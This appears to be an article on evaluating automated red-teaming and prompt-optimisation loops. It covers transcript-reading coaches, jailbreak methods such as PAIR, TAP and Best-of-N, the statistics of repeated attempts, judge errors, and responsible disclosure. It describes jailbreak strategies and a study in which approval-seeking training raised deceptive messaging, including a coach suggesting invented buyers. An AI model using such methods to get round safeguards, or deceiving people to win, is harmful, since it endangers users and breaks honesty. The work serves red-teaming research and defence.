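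Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. The comparison somewhat favours the agents because it uses the strongest of the agents' methods. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve their results.

A smaller experiment shows how to separate the effect of written lessons from that of accumulated training. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol retrain a version of Google's open Gemma 4 model whose refusals had been removed. Every attempt started from the same weights, so Gemma couldn't improve just by training for longer. GPT-6.1 Sol had to use what it had learned from earlier attempts to choose better training examples. It could test its work repeatedly on 338 questions, and Skye and Eam kept another 337 to test the version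 it finally chose.

### When the attacking model refuses

The attacker in these loops is usually a model with its own safety training, so it may refuse to take part. When Anthropic left the attacking model's safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, and 85% of those blocks came at the first request. Most of the blocked sessions therefore ended before the coach had a reply from the target to read.

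A refusal by the attacker can look like a success for the target. Suppose a red team sets 100 goals, and the attacker refuses 80 of them and succeeds on 10 of the other 20. Its success rate is 10% of all the goals but 50% of the goals it attempted. If most of the refusals concern biology, a report by category will make the target look safest on biology, which the red team barely tested.

L2C records refusals by the attacking agents separately from refusals by the target. AutoRISE checks attempts before they reach a target and discards any that begin like a refusal. This keeps the attacker's refusals from counting as failed attacks, but a category that the attacker often refuses will contribute fewer attempts to the success rate. A search that rewards success would then tend to concentrate on subjects the attacker refuses less often.

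Work on defences faces the same obstacle. Skye and Eam left biological and medical questions out of both their sets so that the agent's safeguards wouldn't interrupt the experiment, so their loop couldn't measure whether retraining had made Gemma safer on those subjects.

Anthropic can switch off the safeguards on its own attacking model. An outside red team usually can't, and neither can a criminal who wants to build a copy of Anvil on a public Claude model. Both could use an open model that doesn't refuse, but if it is weaker than Anthropic's best, it will probably find fewer of the target's weaknesses.

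## Whether reading the transcripts causes the improvement

Suppose a model rewrites the bicycle seller's prompt 20 times without reading a single transcript. Some of the rewrites will be better than others by chance. Say their true win rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each one plays 50 test games. On average, the rewrite with the best record will win about 66% of its test games. Most of that 16-point gain is luck, but its true win rate will still average about 55%. The loop will have found a prompt that would keep its 5-point advantage in new games, without any diagnosis of why earlier games were lost.

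A coach that reads transcripts also benefits from trying many prompts and keeping the best. To find out what the reading adds, researchers have to rerun the search without it and keep everything else the same.

### Controls that would show it

Each control below replaces the real transcripts with something else. The right-hand column gives the likely reason why a control might do as well as the full loop.

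| What the coach works from | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|
| The current best prompt, which it rewrites at random | Trying and selecting rewrites is enough |
| The starting prompt, from which it writes *N* separate drafts (best-of-*N*) | One good draft is enough, and repeated revision adds nothing |
| Earlier prompts and their scores | The coach needs to know what worked, but not why |
| Transcripts from unrelated games | Any advice about good play helps |
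| Real transcripts with wrong verdicts | The coach learns from how the player behaves, but not from which games it lost |

The token budgets should match too, so a control that skips reading the transcripts should be allowed to spend those tokens on more rewrites. Prompt length could also explain the improvement, because a coach tends to write long prompts, and a long prompt of general advice might do just as well. Fu and colleagues tested something close to this when they gave the balloon seller random bargaining tips, which raised its price about as much as the critic's advice did.

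### GEPA against other optimisers

The best-known evidence for reading transcripts comes from GEPA's developers, who compared it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that learns from scores alone. With Qwen3 8B as the player, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA improved scores by an average of 9.62 points across six tasks, and GRPO by 3.68. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

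GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, though by only 0.7 points on one set of mathematics problems. On the sixth, the 2025 AIME, GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%.

GRPO barely changed the score on some tasks, raising it from 42.3% to 43.3% on HotpotQA and lowering it by a point on IFBench. Either the score alone gave GRPO too little to learn from, or its settings didn't suit these tasks. In the main comparison it trained only a small set of added weights, but Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when it trained all the model's weights.

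The comparison between GEPA and GRPO is useful to someone who can run only a few thousand rollouts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the transcripts because the methods differ in other ways. GEPA changes text instead of weights and keeps a varied pool of candidates. Its coach also receives information that GRPO doesn't, such as the list of articles that a HotpotQA search missed. The rollout counts don't include the calls to the coach. Running GEPA with a coach that sees only scores would be a cleaner test.

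A second comparison used GPT-4.1 Mini and four other versions of prompt optimisers. One of them, Trace, also shows a model the record of a program's run along with feedback.

| Optimiser | Does a model analyse failures? | Average gain over six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Yes | 12.19 |
| TextGrad | Yes | 6.11 |
| MIPROv2, instructions and examples | No | 5.64 |
| MIPROv2, instructions only | No | 4.11 |
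| Trace | Yes | 3.27 |

TextGrad and Trace also read failures, but TextGrad gained half as much as GEPA, and Trace gained less than either version of MIPROv2. Something other than reading must therefore account for much of GEPA's lead. GEPA's rule for choosing parent prompts may explain part of this, since replacing it with greedy selection roughly halved GEPA's gain in the test described earlier.

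Agrawal and colleagues also took the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and gave them, unchanged, to GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised its score by 9.00 points, about three-quarters of the gain from running GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Most of the useful lessons must therefore have been about the tasks, because they helped a model whose mistakes GEPA had never seen. The remaining three points may reflect mistakes specific to GPT-4.1 Mini, but they may also reflect GEPA's use of Qwen3 8B, the weaker model, to write the transferred prompts.

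Other groups have since run GEPA, with mixed results. In Hu and Tang's tests with a small selection set, described earlier, only one of three tasks showed a large gain on held-out examples. Runs like these measure the size of the gain but don't show what causes it.

### Taking the transcripts away

More direct evidence comes from systems that improve a model's harness, the prompts and code around it. *EMHO* (2026) does this for agents that navigate an environment. Its ablation, a test that removes one part of a system at a time, varied both the transcripts and the history of earlier revisions with their scores.

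| | With the history of revisions | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With transcripts | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Without transcripts | 70.0 | 63.3 |

Giving the coach transcripts raised the score by about 7 points when it also had the history and by about 3 when it didn't. Adding the history raised the score more, with or without the transcripts. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 30, so if the test had 30 episodes, the transcripts added only one or two successes. The scores also come from the tasks used in the search, not from held-out tasks.

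*MoMHa* (2026) found a larger effect on an artificial text-classification task. The best accuracy was 57.0% when the coach read full transcripts, 41.0% when it saw only scores, and 34.9% when it saw scores and written summaries. According to the paper, adding summaries did worse than scores alone because the player made several model calls per example and the summaries hid which call had failed. These results come from one task, and each figure is the highest accuracy reached during a search, so luck inflates all three.

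In *AReaL-TIK* (2026), models tried to speed up GPU programs. The complete system made the programs 2.52 times as fast, averaged over five trials. Withholding the records of earlier attempts reduced the speedup the most, to 2.00 times. Giving the coach only correctness and total running time, without the detailed measurements, reduced the speedup less but used more tokens than the complete system.

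*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) paired a strong coach, GPT-5.6-terra, with a small open-weight player, gpt-oss-20b. Success on 50 final tasks fell when the coach was not given traces of what each function in the harness had done. But this change also let the coach make edits of any size anywhere in the program, and each version ran only once. In *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* (2026), the system still found improvements without traces, though less effectively.

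These results all favour giving the coach detailed records, but none shows how much the records help. In two of the systems, information about which revisions had already been tried helped the coach more than the records did.

### Invented mistakes and wrong answers

Removing the transcripts shows whether they help, but not whether the coach understands them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, tested this with GPT-4 as the coach and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B as players. They compared five methods using the same starting prompts and beam search, so the methods differed only in how they wrote new prompts. One method only paraphrased the current prompt, and on many tasks it did about as well as the methods that analysed mistakes, including ProTeGi. Ma and colleagues ran each method three times and reported only its best run, so small differences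 are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

The coach then received invented mistakes, which software produced by flipping the player's answers on the training examples and sampling "errors" from the altered set. With Llama 2 as the player, the final prompts did about as well on three of the four tasks as prompts based on real mistakes, and slightly worse on the fourth, which involved counting objects.

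Ma and colleagues' explanation, based on the coach's comments, is that it may have been guessing from prior knowledge of such tasks. On the counting task, it often commented that the player might not be counting "a" or "an" as one. This made up 20% of its comments on Llama 2's real mistakes, 23% on GPT-3.5's and 12% on the invented ones. It sometimes repeated the comment when the prompt already dealt with the problem. From the second round on, more than half of its comments repeated an earlier one about the same prompt or its ancestors.

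The rest of their paper gives more support for using a coach. They paraphrased prompts that ProTeGi had already revised once or twice. On most tasks, the best results beat the best from paraphrasing the starting prompts, so the coach had added something that rewording alone didn't find.

A coach could also diagnose a fault correctly and see no improvement because the player did not follow the advice. Ma and colleagues inserted one of two simple instructions, either to include the word "Alright" or to repeat the input before answering. On average across the two, Llama 2 followed the instruction less than half the time in most rounds, and GPT-3.5 less than 30% of the time.

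Ma and colleagues therefore tried narrower coaching. The coach identified the step where the player went wrong, broke it into smaller steps, and updated a worked example showing how to follow them. In two rounds, Llama 2's accuracy at counting objects rose from 48.5% to 88.5%. Without the worked example, the final prompt scored 38.5%.

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* repeated several of these controls in 2025 with a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as both coach and player. The tasks were difficult science questions, arithmetic with made-up operations, and logic puzzles about who is lying. In the main comparison, the researchers ran each condition 30 times and accepted every rewrite without testing it.

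| What the coach worked from | Result |
|---|---|
| The prompt, with an instruction to paraphrase it | No better than the starting prompt |
| The prompt, with an instruction to improve it | Better than the starting prompt on science and arithmetic |
| The player's answers and the correct ones | Better than the "improve" instruction on arithmetic and logic |
| The player's answers and wrong "correct" ones | No significant loss on any task |
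| The player's answers alone | Significantly worse on logic only |

If the coach were learning from individual mistakes, false answers should have done serious harm. The researchers think it mostly picked up general points, such as reasoning step by step, keeping answers short enough to avoid the length limit, and not giving up too soon. A transcript can show the need for these even when the answer key is wrong. So this experiment is evidence against accurate diagnosis as the cause of the improvement, but not against reading transcripts, which beat the "improve" instruction on two tasks. False answers may also do moderate harm that the experiment missed, since it had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

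One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles came from a false diagnosis. The player had answered "unknown" for every character in a batch of puzzles. A model acting as critic marked all three characters in one puzzle as truthful, although one character's status could not be determined. The coach concluded that these puzzles always have definite answers and told the player never to accept "unknown" too early. The conclusion was false, but the advice raised accuracy because "unknown" was usually the wrong answer. Coaches that saw the real answers wrote more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before giving up, but the player often gave up anyway.

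The same paper measured how much of the improvement came from extra attempts. In one set-up on the logic puzzles, the loop tested each new prompt and kept it only if it scored higher. This was significantly better than accepting every rewrite when the loop tried five new prompts per round, but not when it tried one. The benefit of selection therefore seems to have come mainly from having more prompts to choose from, which a loop without a coach would also have.

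### Attacks that improve without a diagnosis

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the parts of REPRO by removing them one at a time. Each version attacked two targets on the same 50 JailbreakBench goals, with at most 100 rounds per goal and no stored attacks from earlier searches. The table gives the attack success rate as a share of goals.

| Version | GPT-4o Mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 98% |
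| No analysis of refusals | 100% | 94% |
| No crossover | 90% | 90% |
| Strategies chosen at random | 88% | 90% |
| No candidates carried over between rounds | 90% | 94% |

Without the analysis, REPRO no longer sorted refusals into types, matched them with strategies or tracked what it had tried on each goal. It could still choose strategies by how often they had worked. Removing the analysis made no difference against GPT-4o Mini. Against Llama, REPRO achieved two fewer goals, which could easily be luck. Choosing strategies at random reduced the number of goals achieved by six against GPT-4o Mini and four against Llama. This suggests that counting successes helped more than interpreting failures, although random choice also stopped REPRO from using its diagnoses to pick a strategy.

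The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Each version ran once, and Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that reliably detecting the observed differences would take 93 to 140 goals. They suggest that refusal analysis is meant for difficult goals and may need more than 100 rounds to show a benefit. But the complete version failed on only one goal across both targets, so more rounds could have added at most one success. A fairer test would use targets that resist most attacks.

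Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, do not diagnose failed attempts. They start from a collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics. In each trial, software draws 500 random combinations, and a neural network with only 2,201 weights picks one. An attacker model uses it to write an attempt, a judge rules on the target's reply, and the network learns only from that verdict.

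The control picks combinations at random and uses the same attacker, judge and number of trials. The table gives the share of 10,000 attempts that succeeded. The cautious version of the network explores more than the aggressive version, which concentrates on what has worked.

| Target | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
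| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

The cautious version's successful attacks were about as varied as the random method's, while the aggressive version's were more alike. After training against Mistral 7B, the aggressive network succeeded in 25% of attempts against Llama 3 70B without further training. Some of what it learned therefore transferred to another model, as GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B did.

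A search can therefore learn a great deal from verdicts, but this one needed thousands of them and a library of tactics that people had already discovered. The network receives each text as a set of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, so one success raises its estimate for related tactics too. It can't invent a tactic that isn't in the library, whereas a coach that reads a refusal might.

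Zymet and colleagues also report success on 93% of HarmBench goals against Llama 3 70B, compared with 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 22% for PAIR. This comparison is weaker evidence, because they copied the other methods' rates from an earlier paper and allowed their own method up to 150 attempts per goal. With 150 independent attempts per goal, an attacker that succeeds on 2% of attempts would achieve 95% of goals.

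### When reading should pay

One reply to the critics is that coaches have improved. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much weaker than the models of 2026. In the replay tests described earlier, newer models could often suggest a move that rescued a lost run, although they were still poor at finding the decisive step in coding tasks. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* used one of these newer coaches, and its results got worse without the traces.

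But a stronger coach also needs transcripts less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved two of its three prompts when it was only told to improve them, and *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* notes that modern models write a fairly complex prompt at the first step. Researchers therefore have to rerun the controls with each new coach instead of assuming that a stronger one makes better use of the transcripts.

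The price of a rollout matters as well. Let *T* be the cost of testing one candidate, *c* the extra cost of having a coach read transcripts, and *p* and *q* the chances that a blind rewrite and a coached one are real improvements. If the improvements are equally large and the test always recognises them, then

```
blind rewriting:   cost per improvement = T / p
with a coach:      cost per improvement = (T + c) / q

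reading pays when  c < T × (q/p − 1)
```

Suppose having a coach read the transcripts costs $1 per candidate and raises the chance of an improvement from 10% to 15%. If each candidate is tested on 50 games at one cent each, finding an improvement costs $5 on average with blind rewriting and $10 with a coach. At 20 cents a game, it costs $100 with blind rewriting and about $73 with a coach. Zymet and colleagues were in the first situation, because they had small targets they could query 10,000 times. A developer whose agent works for an hour on each task is in the second.

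If reading doesn't make improvements more likely, so that *q* equals *p*, it is never worthwhile, however many resources the games take. The record therefore has to contain information the coach couldn't have guessed. A compiler error or a list of missing articles contains such information, but a stock refusal contains little and an empty reply contains none.

The coach must also be able to interpret the record, and the player must be able to act on the advice. In Ma and colleagues' test, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 often did not follow even simple instructions.

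## Checking that a reported improvement or attack success is real

Suppose a buyer tries to get the bicycle seller to reveal its lowest price, using a message that works 3% of the time. If it fails, the buyer can start a new conversation and send it again. Each attempt fails 97% of the time, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that *K* of them all fail is 0.97 multiplied by itself *K* times. For an attack that works with probability *p*, this gives

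```
chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K
```

| | 1 try | 24 tries | 100 tries | 150 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that works 3% of the time | 3% | 52% | 95% | 99% |
| A judge that wrongly accepts 2% of failures | 2% | 38% | 87% | 95% |

A success rate per goal means little without the number of tries allowed for each goal. REPRO makes 24 tries before it revises anything, while Zymet and colleagues allowed up to 150 per goal. The same weak attack could achieve about half of its goals with 24 tries at each and nearly all of them with 150.

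Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that repeating requests can be enough to raise the measured success rate. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 at an ordinary randomness setting, and a judge model checked whether each reply was specific and convincing. The judge counted no successes with one try per request, but with 100 tries it counted a success on half of the requests.

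### Goals of different difficulty

The formula applies to a single goal, and an average over many goals can hide large differences between them. An attack that succeeds in 3% of attempts overall may have a 3% chance on every goal, or it may always work on 3% of goals and never on the rest. After 100 tries per goal, it would succeed at least once on about 95% of goals in the first case, but still only 3% in the second.

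The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the number of tries allowed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 Mini. The one that made small random changes to the text of each request did worse than the other on a single try, but had overtaken it by 15 tries.

Feng and colleagues also estimate the success rate at a large budget from a smaller test:

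```
ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n / N)^α
```

The software calculates α from how the number of successes varies between goals. A small α means many goals have almost no chance of success, so extra tries help little. If 40% of goals succeed within 100 tries, the formula predicts about 70% after 1,000 tries when α is 0.3, but 52% when α is 0.1. Predictions for 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries per goal, were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

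Extrapolating much further is riskier. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that steady growth of this kind depends on how many tasks have a success rate close to zero, and 100 tries are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.01% from zero. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that attack success follows such a clean law.

These formulas also assume that no attempt uses lessons from earlier ones. Attempts in a coaching loop do, so the loop's success rate has to be measured at several attempt counts and compared with the success rate of the same number of fresh attempts.

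### False successes

The table's second row applies the same formula to the judge. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, the chance of at least one false success in 24 tries is 38%, even if the target never complies. This affects any search that stops when its judge accepts a reply, such as Alotaibi and Ahmed's REPRO.

More tries also make the reported successes less trustworthy. Suppose a red team has 100 goals. On 50 of them, each attempt has a 10% chance of working, and on the other 50 nothing works. The judge accepts every real success and wrongly accepts 2% of failures. With up to 24 tries per goal, the search reports success on about 67 goals, of which 40 are real. With up to 100 tries, it reports 93, of which 42 are real. Nearly all the additional successes are false because most of the goals without a reported success after 24 tries are impossible.

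*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same pattern in programming. Models kept writing programs until one passed a limited set of tests, and that program was then checked with a more thorough set. Harder problems needed more attempts and produced more programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. When a wrong program carried a penalty, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, even ignoring the compute each attempt used.

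Optimising against a judge makes the problem worse than this arithmetic suggests. Suppose a judge with a 2% overall error rate wrongly accepts half of all replies written as numbered lists. An attack that happens to produce numbered lists will score well, so the loop keeps it and varies it. Most of the next generation's replies will then be numbered lists, and the judge's error rate on them will be close to 50%. If the loop also saves its successes for reuse, the mistake will carry over to other goals.

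*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human ratings of 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. As the attacks progressed, people did not consistently rate the replies as more harmful. One attack used a judge's verdicts to guide its search. A different judge, tested on the replies this attack drew from Llama 3.1 8B, was slightly worse than chance at scoring harmful replies above harmless ones.

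Overall, the four judges in the study did little better than chance. They would have scored higher on a typical mix of replies, but people labelled only replies that a fifth judge had already accepted, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The result is still relevant when a second judge is used to check a search's successes, because that judge also sees only replies that another judge has accepted.

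In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per goal, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes. They recommend collecting several replies that the judge accepts for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of accepted replies are real successes, five independent ones have an 83% chance of including at least one real success. The benefit is smaller if the judge makes the same mistake on all five.

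### Judging the successes again

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study of three Anthropic models, shows how much a second judgement can change the measured success rate of attacks. The table compares the share of attempts that the search's own scorer flagged with the share that at least four of five other models confirmed. The flagged shares are calculated from Franco's confirmed counts and the percentage of flagged replies that were confirmed.

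| Attack and target | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Opus 4.8 | 49% | 7.7% |
| TAP, Opus 4.8 | 16% | 8.5% |
| PAP, Opus 4.8 | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| PAIR, Fable 5 | 16% | 4.7% |
| TAP, Fable 5 | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| PAP, Fable 5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| TAP, Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| PAP, Fable 5.1 | 11% | 7.6% |

Based on the scorer alone, PAIR was three times as successful as TAP against Opus 4.8, but after the second judgement TAP was slightly ahead. The second judgement also reversed the order of TAP and PAP against Fable 5.1. Adaptive attacks still did far better than fixed disguises.

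The confirmed rates depend on the judges and the voting rule. An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, from June 2026, used three judges and a majority vote. One judge accepted at least 99% of the flagged replies, so in practice a reply needed approval from only one of the other two. The highest success rate for any attack was 11.5% against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. With the new judges and a stricter rule, these rates fell to 8.5% and 5.0%.

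Franco kept every judge's verdict, so the published results include rates under other rules. These are for TAP and PAP combined:

| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least three | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least four | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All five | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough, and much better if the rule requires four. The last row depends heavily on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which accepted only 20% of the flagged replies, while each of the other four judges accepted 58% to 67%.

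A panel can remove false successes but can't recover real ones that the first scorer missed, because those are never passed to it. Its members can also make the same mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some kinds of request, the judges almost all agreed with each other but disagreed with people. Those judges were older and mostly smaller than the models on Franco's panel, but Franco hasn't had people check the panel's verdicts on a large scale.

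Anyone who checks judges' verdicts by hand should read whole replies. In a small manual check of replies that all five judges had accepted, Franco found that about a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing. Most of these went on to provide what the attacker wanted. A person who read only the openings would have wrongly concluded that the judges were too lenient.

### Scoring one attack many times

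Re-judging shows whether a reply was harmful, but not whether the attack would work again. To measure how often attacks work, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) generated 384 attacks, sent each one 50 times and calculated a separate success rate for each in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. Most attacks rarely worked, while a smaller group succeeded much more often.

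If each attack gets only one try, one that works 3% of the time can look as successful as one that works 60% of the time. A coach comparing the two would then look for a shared strength that may not exist. Repeating each attack also helps a defender decide what to fix first, since an attacker is more likely to discover an attack that usually works.

Freenor and colleagues used these rates to improve the attacker. Software found pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates, and GPT-4o used the pairs to write ten possible additions to the attacker's prompt. The best addition improved the attacks more than an addition based on pairs in which each attack was tried only once, with one succeeding and the other failing.

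The comparison gives repeated scoring an advantage, because scoring each attack 50 times takes 50 times as many attempts. Those attempts could have tested 19,200 different attacks, which might have given the coach more to learn from. GPT-4o was also the attacker, target, coach and judge, so the result may not apply to other models. Repetition also doesn't correct a judge that makes the same mistake each time, so an attack could score 100% by reliably producing a harmless reply that the judge wrongly counts as a success.

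### Comparing rates from different studies

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must describe quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately.

In a study of Llama 2, a method that varied the model's randomness settings achieved 89% of goals, compared with 31% for GCG. The first method had 392 replies per goal to choose from, while GCG had one. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 replies as well. Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with human testers avoided this problem by including results at equal numbers of requests.

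Giving two attacks the same number of replies from the target model can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna. One repeatedly reworded the request and could use up to 25 replies per goal, while the other used a fictional scenario and got a single reply. The rewording attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher. When both attacks were limited to five replies, its success rate was 50 points lower. The rewording attack was also cut from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

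The simplest baseline is to repeat the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks on the same model, and less than 60% for most of the others. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two studies used different judges. But unless an attack clearly beats repetition, its success rate isn't evidence that its technique works.

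Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. The earlier study had reported very high success rates for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in that category and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, so a target that answers the other nine isn't necessarily unsafe.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language for which models have little training data. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases rated the attacks successful on 96.0% of goals, averaged over three target models. The judge model that checked for specific and convincing replies rated them successful on 2.7%. Of 50 final replies from Vicuna that the researchers examined, 31 only translated the request back into English.

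Using the same judge for every target doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

```
measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

h = share of real successes the judge accepts
f = share of failures the judge accepts
```

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two targets both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes for the first target, but 76% and 16% for the second. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so a study should report the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates for each target and each attack.

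### Gains that don't carry over

A candidate's improvement may also be limited to the opponent it was developed against. In Franco's results, on goals about exploiting software flaws, TAP and PAP succeeded in 21.9% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and in none against either Fable model. On psychological manipulation, they succeeded most often against Fable 5.1, at 45.6%. A loop that learned only from Opus 4.8 might therefore focus mostly on weaknesses the other two models don't have.

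Companies also update hosted models without notice. If the starting prompt was tested in March and the final prompt in June, an update to the opponent model may have caused the gain. Rerunning both prompts on the same day rules this out.

A loop can also raise its average success rate by narrowing what it attempts. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 10% of cybersecurity attempts and 40% of manipulation attempts. Its overall success rate is 25% if it divides its attempts equally, but 37% if it devotes 90% of them to manipulation, even though its attacks are no better. Fixing the number of attempts in each category prevents this, but doesn't show whether the successes within a category all use the same trick.

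Leaked answers are another risk. Suppose the bicycle game's software records the seller's secret limit of $160 in the transcript, and the buyer's coach reads it. In the next prompt, the coach could tell the buyer to offer $160 and never go higher. The buyer would win the next game without learning to negotiate. Playing the test games with new limits would expose the leak. In a red-teaming game with a secret password, the final test should use a new password.

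### Winning by unwanted means

Even a gain that holds up against new opponents may come from behaviour that the owner would reject. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured this in three simulated competitions for writing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o Mini played an audience of 20 different people who explained their reactions and picked a favourite.

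El and Zou trained the models' weights, so this was not a coaching loop in the sense used here. One training method taught a model to produce messages like those the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, then used GPT-4o to check their messages about products, candidates and news events not seen in training. The table gives the results for text feedback, measuring disinformation for elections and social media and misrepresentation for sales.

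| Model and task | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

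The study's best-known figures sound more dramatic than the results in its table. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the two results come from different training methods.

El and Zou measured five kinds of unwanted behaviour in Qwen and Llama, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful acts. The behaviour got worse in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell even as its posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but sold barely better, so the added deception wasn't always what won over the audience. The experiment shows that training for approval can increase deception, but it doesn't show that this always happens.

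A coaching loop creates a similar risk because it also keeps whatever wins. In the balloon game, for example, one suggestion was to invent other interested buyers. An owner can find such an instruction by reading the prompt, which isn't possible with trained weights. But a prompt that only asks for "more persuasive" messages could lead to the same deception without mentioning it.

The owner should therefore count false claims separately from wins. If the loop combines the two into one score, a large enough gain in sales can outweigh an increase in false claims. Small increases in false claims take many games to detect. By the earlier formula for comparing win rates, reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 games with each prompt.

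### A checklist for accepting a result

1. Find out whether the success rate is a share of attempts or of goals, and how many tries each goal received.
2. Compare the result with the starting prompt or unchanged request, using the same budget, judge and model version.
3. Test the final candidate on tasks and opponents that played no part in coaching or selection, since the best score in a search is partly luck.
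4. Have a judge that did not guide the search review the successes, and have people read a sample of complete replies, including some that the judge rejected.
5. Report the judge's two error rates for each target and attack.
6. Repeat the most important attacks many times and report how often each one works.
7. Break the results down by category, and check how many different weaknesses the successes involve.
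8. Change any secret or answer that could have leaked, and test again.
9. Measure deception and other unwanted behaviour separately.
10. Run the whole search more than once if the claim is about the method rather than one prompt or attack.

A developer fixing a single weakness can skip some of these steps, because one confirmed harmful reply proves that the weakness exists, whatever the success rate. The full list matters when someone claims that one method, model or version is better than another.

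### Storing and disclosing attacks

A useful record of an evolved attack includes its text, the target's full reply, the model version and settings, each judge's verdict, and the earlier attack it came from. Records should cover failed attempts too. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't correct published comparisons because the original researchers hadn't kept detailed enough logs. Franco stored the verdicts, so new voting rules could be applied without judging the replies again.

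These records are dangerous if misused, because they contain working attacks and the harmful replies they produced. A red team can keep the full text in an encrypted store that logs who opens it, and give most staff only the scores, categories and descriptions. A developer that replays stored attacks after each update should keep some of them out of the target's training data. Otherwise the target may learn to refuse those exact messages while remaining vulnerable to similar ones.

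The red team should privately send the developer the full attack, with enough detail to reproduce it, before publishing anything about it. If the attack also works on other companies' models, those companies should get the same warning. The public report can then describe the method, budget, judges and success rates but leave out the attack itself.

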